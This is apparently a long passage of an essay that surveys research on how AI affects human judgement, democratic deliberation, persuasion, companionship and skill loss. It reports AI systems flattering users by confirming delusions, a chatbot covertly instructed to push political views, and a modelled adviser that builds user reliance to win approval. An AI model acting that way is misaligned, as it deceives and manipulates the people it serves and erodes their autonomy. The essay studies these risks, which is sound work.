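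People can also rely on software too little. When Kentucky gave its judges a tool for assessing defendants' risk, they adjusted their decisions at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. So delegation can fade on its own, at least when judges have the authority and confidence to ignore the tool.

Human review can make an AI system's decisions less accurate. If the system gets 10 out of 1,000 benefit claims wrong, a reviewer might catch half of those errors but also overturn 1% of the correct decisions, about 10 of them. The office would then make about 15 mistakes instead of 10. As AI systems become more accurate, it gets harder to defend human review as a way of reducing errors. The better arguments for it may be that a claimant can question a person, and that a person can refuse to carry out a cruel policy.

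An office that wants real review can ask staff to decide before they see the AI's answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises research showing that this reduces over-reliance, but that people like and trust it less than designs that show the answer immediately. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests looking for rubber-stamping by checking whether officials approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them, and how often they disagree. An official who never disagrees may not be checking the recommendations, or the AI may rarely be wrong. Managers could find out by adding a few deliberate errors to the official's files and seeing whether she catches them.

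### Could AI give citizens more say?

The same technology could help people outside government. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) consider how AI agents might strain and strengthen democracy. They fear that agents will displace office workers and feed populist anger, give a few companies great power over the state, and provide would-be autocrats with precise surveillance. An obedient AI bureaucracy would let a leader wear the state "like an exoskeleton", with no officials who might refuse an order.

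They also see three ways in which agents could help citizens. An agent could be a "cognitive prosthetic" that helps someone understand a complicated choice and act on her considered aims. It could be a shield that warns her of manipulation or surveillance. Or it could be an advocate. A tenant's agent might notice that her landlord had missed the deadline to repair her radiators, file a complaint, and find forty of the landlord's other tenants with the same problem. Today most of them would probably give up, because organising takes too much time.

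AI agents that file complaints for tenants could make the tribunals' backlog worse. If every tenant uses one, the tribunal may need AI to read the complaints, leaving AI systems to handle both sides of the exchange. Much also depends on who controls the agents. Lazar and Cuéllar's hopes rest on open and widespread access to good models, and a tenant could hardly rely on an agent owned by her landlord's business partner.

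Lazar and Cuéllar think people should continue to set the agenda, form a common will and make the final choice, however good AI agents become. They reason that every collective decision disappoints somebody, and the losers can reasonably accept it only if they can see how it was made and challenge it. They can do this with a vote count but not with a neural network's ranking of policies, however accurate it is. Lazar and Cuéllar don't forecast whether agents will do more harm than good, and they write about agents that act as tools under some human supervision. More independent systems would make the limits they propose on delegation more important and harder to enforce.

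AI may be able to support deliberation without replacing the people who deliberate. In a 2024 study in *Science*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down an opinion on a political question. The system drafted a statement that the whole group might support, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the members wrote to the machine and not to each other, so they may have found a shared position without learning to understand anyone who disagreed with them.

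Larger trials have involved real public decisions. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, went online to propose ideas for the city's future and vote on one another's. That was about a tenth of the city, a larger share than most town meetings attract. Google's AI tools helped summarise more than a million votes. But officials were free to ignore the residents' advice.

People may also be reluctant to join deliberations run by AI. In a German survey experiment, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to take part if AI would run the deliberation, and expected it to be worse. More fundamentally, Farrell and Han (2025) argue in *AI and Democratic Publics* that research on improving democracy with AI makes strong, often unstated assumptions about how democracy works and where it goes wrong. The Habermas Machine, for example, succeeds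 if people agree more, but tenants who discover that they share a bad landlord might do better to openly disagree with him.

Taiwan has used AI-assisted deliberation to inform legislation. In 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people about fraudulent online advertising, then brought about 450 of them together in small online groups, where AI helped run and summarise the discussions. The participants supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements, and within months the legislature passed a law requiring this. The ministry chose the topic and elected legislators made the final decision, so AI did little beyond taking notes and helping to chair the discussions.

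## How could AI shape what people believe and want?

Elections and markets respond to what people want, regardless of how they came to want it. If someone else has instilled those aims, even an honest vote count reflects that person's influence, and a thriving market sells people what they were led to want. By shaping people's desires, AI could weaken popular control even if every vote counted, every household had money to spend and every official was free to refuse.

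Everybody's aims come from somewhere. Parents, schools and advertisers shaped them long before AI did, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western belief in individual freedom would have puzzled people in many earlier cultures. AI's influence threatens a person's autonomy only when it is manipulative, for example because it hides its purpose or relies on falsehoods she can't detect. (Whether people are free if they have merely learned to like what they are given is a separate philosophical dispute.)

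AI could shape what people believe and want in three ways. People can use it to persuade others, it can select the news and arguments people see, and it can supply the songs, stories and companionship from which people get many of their values. Researchers have tested persuasion thoroughly but know much less about the other two.

### Can AI out-argue people?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paired people recruited online with a human or AI persuader, without telling them which, for a text conversation about one of ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

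The human persuaders were skilled, prepared and motivated. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
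|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down, it made only 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

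False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants who heard a higher proportion of falsehoods were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. A person who changes her mind after learning 37 facts is better informed, and her new opinion is arguably more her own than the old one. If many of the 37 claims were false, someone has deceived her, but she would probably feel just as well informed.

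The AI also persuaded people to donate money. In a separate experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with an AI for donations to the charity. Each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

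Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, usually ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

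### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

These participants had agreed to a long conversation about politics, which few people seek out. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what might happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to push a political view during everyday use.

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group had a version that argued against their existing opinion of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The researchers chose the topic partly because few Americans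 have firm opinions about it. AI companies also have an interest in the policy, since it might soften the effects of the unemployment they cause.

The researchers asked participants whether they supported a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point figure is uncertain, and the true effect could be zero or nearly 4 points. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, did find an effect from the hidden argument, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

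The result was weak partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested questions to the home page. But even after adjusting for people who never received the argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect less than a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably not very persuasive.

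Users of the altered chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would presumably lose more of them.

A determined company could still be more persuasive than the researchers were. It could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, and it would have years, not weeks, to win its users' trust. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive messages, whereas the company's users wouldn't know to expect them. But opinions about abortion or a presidential candidate would be harder to shift than opinions about basic income.

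### What does this mean for elections?

The experiment ended about five weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, yet only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned them. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week would still receive about 10,000 requests for such advice each week.

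Chatbots can shift support for candidates when people talk to them about politics. In American trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a six-minute conversation moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, more than a typical video advertisement does. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that leading AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

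The effect of chatbot persuasion on an election depends at least as much on how many voters talk to the chatbot as on how persuasive it is. Suppose a campaign's chatbot persuades 3 of every 100 voters who talk to it to switch from the other side. If one voter in twenty talks to it, 0.15% of votes switch and the margin between the candidates changes by 0.3 percentage points, which matters only in a very close race. If half of all voters do, the margin changes by 3 points, enough to decide many competitive seats.

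Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some now reportedly use AI to answer voters' replies. But a campaign can't pay every voter to argue with it for 14 minutes, as researchers pay their participants to do. Rival campaigns can also buy similar systems, and some of their efforts would then cancel out.

Even then, the companies that supply the models would influence both sides, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. For example, a company could stop its model from defending a tax on AI profits, and so weaken that cause whichever party took it up. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists who cannot afford professional campaigners.

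Telling voters that a message came from AI would probably not make it much less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which most participants believed the labels, but the messages were just as persuasive with them. Labels may even help some messages, since research covered in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* found that people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI.

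Labels can still be justified, since voters may want to know whether a person or an AI is addressing them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion does not examine whether people regard it as legitimate. A voter might resent an AI that posed as a volunteer even if it failed to change her mind.

### When a chatbot selects the news

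A chatbot that answers questions about the news can influence users' opinions without having to bring up the subject, because users have already asked about it. Suppose someone asks why nurses are on strike. The chatbot reads ten articles and summarises three that mention the harm to patients but not the nurses' pay. Its answer could be one-sided even if every sentence in it is true.

Cruder attempts are easy to spot. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users soon noticed. But a selective summary of a strike would look like an ordinary answer. Outsiders could also bias chatbots' answers by writing web pages designed to influence them. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that biased sources might change opinions more than their hidden instruction did.

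One proposal is for independent auditors to put the same questions to a chatbot at intervals and look for changes. This should work well if a company suddenly makes its chatbot favour one party, particularly across many topics. A chatbot that had always been selective about which facts it included would be harder to audit, because the auditors would first have to agree on what a fair summary of a strike, for example, would include.

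AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, even though such beliefs are reputed to be hard to change. The open conversation in their own study moved opinions of basic income by less, 0.36 standard deviations. Another study, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI conversations increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches.

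But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI used the same skill to convince people to believe conspiracy theories. A chatbot's effect on what people believe therefore depends a lot on what its owners tell it to do and what its users would otherwise have read. Someone who used to get her news from a group chat full of rumours would probably be better informed by a mildly biased chatbot, but she would be relying on its owners to keep valuing accuracy.

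### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument that borrows from the study of evolution. They treat beliefs, customs, recipes and songs as things that compete, and that spread when people adopt them and pass them on. Some, such as a good way to preserve food, spread because they are useful. Others, such as a chain letter that threatens bad luck, exploit people's weaknesses. Both kinds have always needed people to spread them, which limited how harmful they could become. If a community's beliefs ruined it, other communities tended to displace it, and the beliefs disappeared too.

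The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America. Because they had no children, they depended on converts and adopted orphans, and today only a handful remain to spread their beliefs. If AI systems had been able to write Shaker sermons, recommend them and discuss them with one another, the doctrine could have kept spreading even with no Shakers left. Celibacy did outsiders no harm, but an ideology that encouraged violence could also spread this way without human followers.

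AI would loosen this limit further if it also chose which ideas spread. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that it might favour ideas that are easy for AI systems to understand and transmit, or that benefit those systems. It could also test far more versions of a rumour or political slogan than people could, and keep whichever held attention best. People took years to become wary of spam email and might not have that long to become wary of each new trick.

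The paper's example of a pattern that suits machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the data used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating. The episode shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through human culture, but not that it can thrive without human interest.

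Much of the rest of the argument is conjecture, and Kulveit and colleagues mostly write that it "could" or "might" happen. No one has observed AI systems becoming an audience whose tastes steer human culture, or a harmful ideology surviving without human believers. The need for human believers also limited harmful culture less than the argument may suggest. Foot-binding crippled girls in China for centuries without destroying the society that practised it.

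I also think the argument depends on AI having power outside culture. People could ignore a violent ideology that circulated only among AI systems writing stories for one another. The ideology would threaten people if those systems also ran the police or the food supply, or could persuade people to act on it.

### Machine-made music

Music streaming gives some idea of how much human culture AI has displaced so far. Deezer, a French streaming service, detects fully AI-generated songs. The table combines figures from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) and the company's announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

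| Date | AI-generated tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | Share of listening (streams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| April 2026 | About 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

The gap between uploads and listening is even wider than stream counts suggest, because Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. In a typical fraud, someone generates thousands of songs and has software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. If the same rate applied in 2026, real listeners to AI music would account for less than half a percent of all streams. The fraud resembles the culture without people that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since software both makes and plays the songs, although a person still runs it for the money.

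Many people dislike the idea of AI music, though apparently not because it sounds worse. In a survey for Deezer of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% failed to tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test, yet 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter AI music out. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, so its customers seldom come across them by accident. On Spotify, The Star reports, AI-generated bands have attracted millions of streams without listeners being told what they are. People's influence over what music gets heard may therefore depend more on a few companies' recommendation policies than on how many songs AI produces.

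### AI companions

AI has made faster progress as a companion. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look up information (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have social interactions with chatbots (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026).

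These companions have not replaced friends for most young people. About 93% of those in Gallup's survey had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries people most often gave their AI companionship a middling rating. Respondents who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup warns that lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Following the same people over time can at least show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), the study suggests that talking to chatbots does not relieve loneliness and may deepen it. But something else in people's lives could have caused both.

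AI companions could influence what people believe because people listen to those they trust. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers, and participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment had known the chatbot for only a few weeks. A companion that someone had confided in since she was fifteen could know her worries, and she would bring them up herself. It might influence her much more than either experiment suggests, especially if she already lets it settle personal questions of right and wrong. There is no comparable experiment on such long relationships, and a realistic one would be hard to run ethically.

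### Does AI make opinions more alike?

If millions of people consult the same few models, their opinions could converge even if nobody tries to persuade them. Most of the evidence so far concerns writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one trained on human feedback. Essays written with the feedback-trained model were more alike in wording and content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a study by Doshi and Hauser, who found that AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another.

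People who write alike may still hold different opinions. A larger study by Sourati and colleagues, also cited in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the style more uniform but left the core content the same. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives more reason for concern, because AI help influenced the views people expressed in its randomised trials. Still, someone who accepts a suggested sentence in a report for her boss may not believe it, and the essay experiments do not show what the writers thought a month later.

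Convergence would be welcome if it came from people giving up false beliefs, but it could still make elections worse at correcting mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the reason in the eighteenth century. Suppose 1,001 voters choose between two policies, one of which is better, and each voter has a 55% chance of picking it. If they judge independently, their errors largely cancel out and the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If they all instead follow the same AI adviser, which is right 90% of the time, each voter is much more reliable, but the majority is right only 90% of the time because everyone makes the same mistakes.

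Real voters have never formed their views independently, since they watch the same television and copy their friends. Many political questions also have no correct answer, because they depend on what people value. On those questions, the harm from uniformity is that people consider fewer options. If everyone's assistant describes a housing shortage as a problem of planning rules, for instance, fewer people will think to ask whether the city should build homes itself.

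Companies could reduce the uniformity by giving each person a different assistant. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study people who repeatedly write with AI and adapt to it. In the model, a shared assistant can make each writer easier to understand while reducing the variety of language across the population, but personalised assistants preserve that variety under some conditions. This result may not carry over from language to opinions. A personalised assistant might protect a user's unusual views by never challenging them, which could preserve her mistakes as well as her values.

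## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

A driver who follows her phone's directions every day gradually stops checking them, and after a year she may be unable to find the way alone. She has lost a skill, but she still decides where to go. She would be much worse off if the phone had also shaped her wishes until its suggestions of where to go felt like her own ideas.

People can hand over a task without losing the skill, as when an accountant lets software add up her columns but can still add. Losing a skill doesn't always reduce people's control of their aims, either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They argue that losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them.

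This test is sensible but harder to apply than the example suggests, because people may need a skill to notice that a tool has stopped serving them. If a navigation app began sending drivers past restaurants that paid for the traffic, only drivers who knew the roads would notice the detour. The ability to follow an argument or weigh evidence matters more than either kind of navigation, since most of a citizen's judgements depend on it.

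### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose a resident is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Her AI assistant might wrongly tell her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she normally would not. Or, short of time, she might let it write her comment to the council and submit one that misstates her view.

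The researchers looked for these three kinds of distortion in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models rated the conversations and summarised the patterns in them.

| What the AI could distort | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
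| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI to say what is right | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Actions | The user leaves decisions in many areas of life to the AI | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |

About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs and 300,000 with severely vulnerable people.

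The risk was much higher in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A chatbot used mainly for companionship might therefore have a much higher overall rate.

The AI more often agreed too readily with users' beliefs than invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. For example, it answered "CONFIRMED" to someone who thought that relatives and intelligence services were stalking them. Other users asked whether their partners were manipulative and accepted its answer. Some had the AI write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying.

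All of these rates measure potential rather than proven harm. Sharma and colleagues compare the AI to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what she understands about her health. Whether this disempowers the patient depends on how the doctor uses that control. Similarly, an AI that tells a user her partner is abusive may be right, in which case the exchange may not have harmed her.

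The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some of them regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret following the AI's advice may never go back and say so. However, the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether AI encourages false beliefs more than friends, horoscopes and internet forums already do.

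The rates of severe cases are approximate. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the AI could still have often confused moderate cases with severe ones.

Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, whose product they studied and which would presumably prefer a low number. The other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and a high number would support its theory. Outsiders cannot check the private conversations, but the researchers published their prompts so that other companies could repeat the analysis.

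### Is the problem growing, and do users mind?

Sharma and colleagues studied trends over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Personal topics became more common, but this explains only part of the rise, because the rates also increased within those topics.

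The sharp increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in the AI. It may also be that little changed except who gave ratings. As models improve, fewer people have basic failures to complain about, so emotional conversations make up more of the sample.

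Users rated the flagged conversations higher than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, and many of these users said they regretted it. A company that trained its AI on these ratings would risk rewarding it for misleading people without their noticing.

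The ratings might also reflect a real wish to defer to someone else, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Adults sometimes choose to follow a priest, a coach or a strong-willed spouse, and this doesn't necessarily disempower them. A thumbs up also can't show that the user preferred the answer to a more careful one, because she never saw the alternative.

### A model of an adviser that wants approval

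If an AI adviser's reward depends on its users' approval, it may do better by making them rely on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, explores this with a mathematical model of a person and an AI that can only give advice. On each occasion, she either follows the advice or does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance is the proportion of occasions on which she follows it. It grows when the adviser sends engaging or flattering messages and may fade when they stop. Oberman defines her disempowerment as

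D = V(alone) − E[V(advised)].

V(alone) is the value of what she could have secured without the adviser, and E[V(advised)] is the value she can expect to secure now, given how much she relies on the adviser. Both are measured by the aims she started with.

Suppose she wants to learn the piano, and an evening's practice is worth 1 to her while an evening of television is worth 0. Alone, she would practise on each of the next ten evenings, so V(alone) is 10. (This example ignores the lower weight that the model gives to later evenings.)

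| What the adviser suggests | D if she follows it on 3 evenings | D if she follows it on 6 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Practising as usual | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| A better way of practising, worth 2 an evening | 10 − 13 = −3 | 10 − 16 = −6 |

A negative result means that the adviser has helped her, and the more she relies on a good adviser, the more she gains. But Oberman also considers what she can guarantee herself whatever the adviser suggests. This falls from 10 to 7 to 4 as her reliance grows, even if the adviser is excellent. She is then exposed to domination, because she would suffer if the adviser changed and she kept following it.

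An adviser can win more approval over time by building a user's reliance on it, even though doing so makes each answer slightly worse. In one of Oberman's examples, a message that builds reliance immediately loses the adviser 0.1 points of approval and closes 1% of the gap between the user's reliance and total reliance. Approval then rises in later rounds because people who rely on the adviser second-guess it less. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. If the user's reliance returns to zero after every 15 rounds, the adviser does best by simply answering her questions, but if sessions last 16 rounds, it does better by building some reliance first. Oberman's formulas imply that in an endless relationship where reliance never faded, the adviser would send 64 of these messages and stop once she followed about 47% of its advice. Someone reviewing the messages one at a time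 might find nothing wrong with any of them.

Oberman invented the numbers, and the model has not been fitted to data. The finding that users approve of flagged conversations is consistent with the model but does not show that approval rises as people come to rely on the AI.

Some of the model's assumptions are also unrealistic. The pianist must either obey the adviser or ignore it, whereas a real pianist would learn the better method and use it when deciding on her own. Her aims never change, so the model excludes the most worrying possibility, that the adviser persuades her to stop wanting to play. The model also assumes that she never gets worse at managing alone.

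### Practising with AI and then working without it

Researchers have tested that last assumption most often in education. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. About fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints instead of solutions, and some without AI.

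The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice grades by 48%, but in a later exam without it, they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI. The version that gave hints raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided this harm. But its users did not clearly outperform the pupils without AI in the exam, so their much higher practice grades were a poor measure of what they had learned.

Adults can do worse on their own after only a few minutes with AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited online a series of problems. Half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar but lost access without warning for the last three problems. The table gives the results for those three.

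| Task | People analysed | Solved: had used AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but people with AI could solve enough of them without being able to do fractions. The second experiment tested everyone beforehand, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

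In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The answer-seekers and hint-seekers had done about equally well in the first test, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways.

The AI users had probably practised less and become less willing to make an effort, particularly since their pay did not depend on getting the answers right. A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

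Some longer studies found that a gap remained. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 people. Two days after submitting their code, 41% of those who had used AI could not recall any line of it, compared with 4% of the others. This would be expected if the AI wrote the code, but the AI group also scored lower overall on the quiz about the material.

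### Trials in which AI helped people learn

In other trials, people's own skills improved after they used AI. Fan cites an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had used it to write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised expressing empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

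*Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?* combined 29 experiments and quasi-experiments and found an average improvement of 0.61 standard deviations. The improvement was 0.86 for students who were good at managing their own learning and 0.28 for those who were not, so AI might widen the gap between strong and weak students even if it helps both. Averages in this field may be too high, though. Fan cites a review of AI in mathematics education that found substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

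The pattern across these trials suggests that people learn when they do the thinking themselves and use AI to explain or correct it. Fan calls this explanation a strong candidate but not an established fact. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different AI tools, but not to different ways of thinking while they use them. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), for example, people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. This may be because weaker solvers were more likely to ask for help.

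Records from online platforms cover far more people, but they are harder to interpret. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions over ten years on ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that a chatbot could easily solve than on other problems. There was no such decline under supervision, which makes it likely that many students were using AI. According to Fan, students' scores on later supervised tests fell while their unsupervised scores rose.

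*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of heavy AI use predicted smaller gains in skill among those who seemed to use it instead of practising, but not among those who used it alongside practice. Contests that ban AI and supervise their entrants appeared to admit the second group and exclude the first. Employers who judged both groups by work done with AI might see no difference between them.

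Fan concludes that the evidence does not support a claim in either direction about the population as a whole. The trials that can identify causes are small and specific, and records of how millions of people use general-purpose chatbots do not include tests of what those people can do without them.

### Do experienced doctors lose skills?

Relying on AI may keep pupils from ever learning a skill, and it could also make experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen, and doctors used it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those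 they performed without it in the three months after.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they started using AI for some colonoscopies, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Only 19 doctors took part, but each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

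*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in this study. The study was not randomised, so the season or a different mix of patients could explain the result. It also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients differed before and after. It also notes that neither the average number of adenomas per patient nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

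These last objections are weaker than they look. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. The average number of adenomas per patient fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is close to the relative fall in the main measure. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this drop. The number of advanced growths did stay the same, so if the doctors had become less attentive, they were probably missing the less dangerous adenomas.

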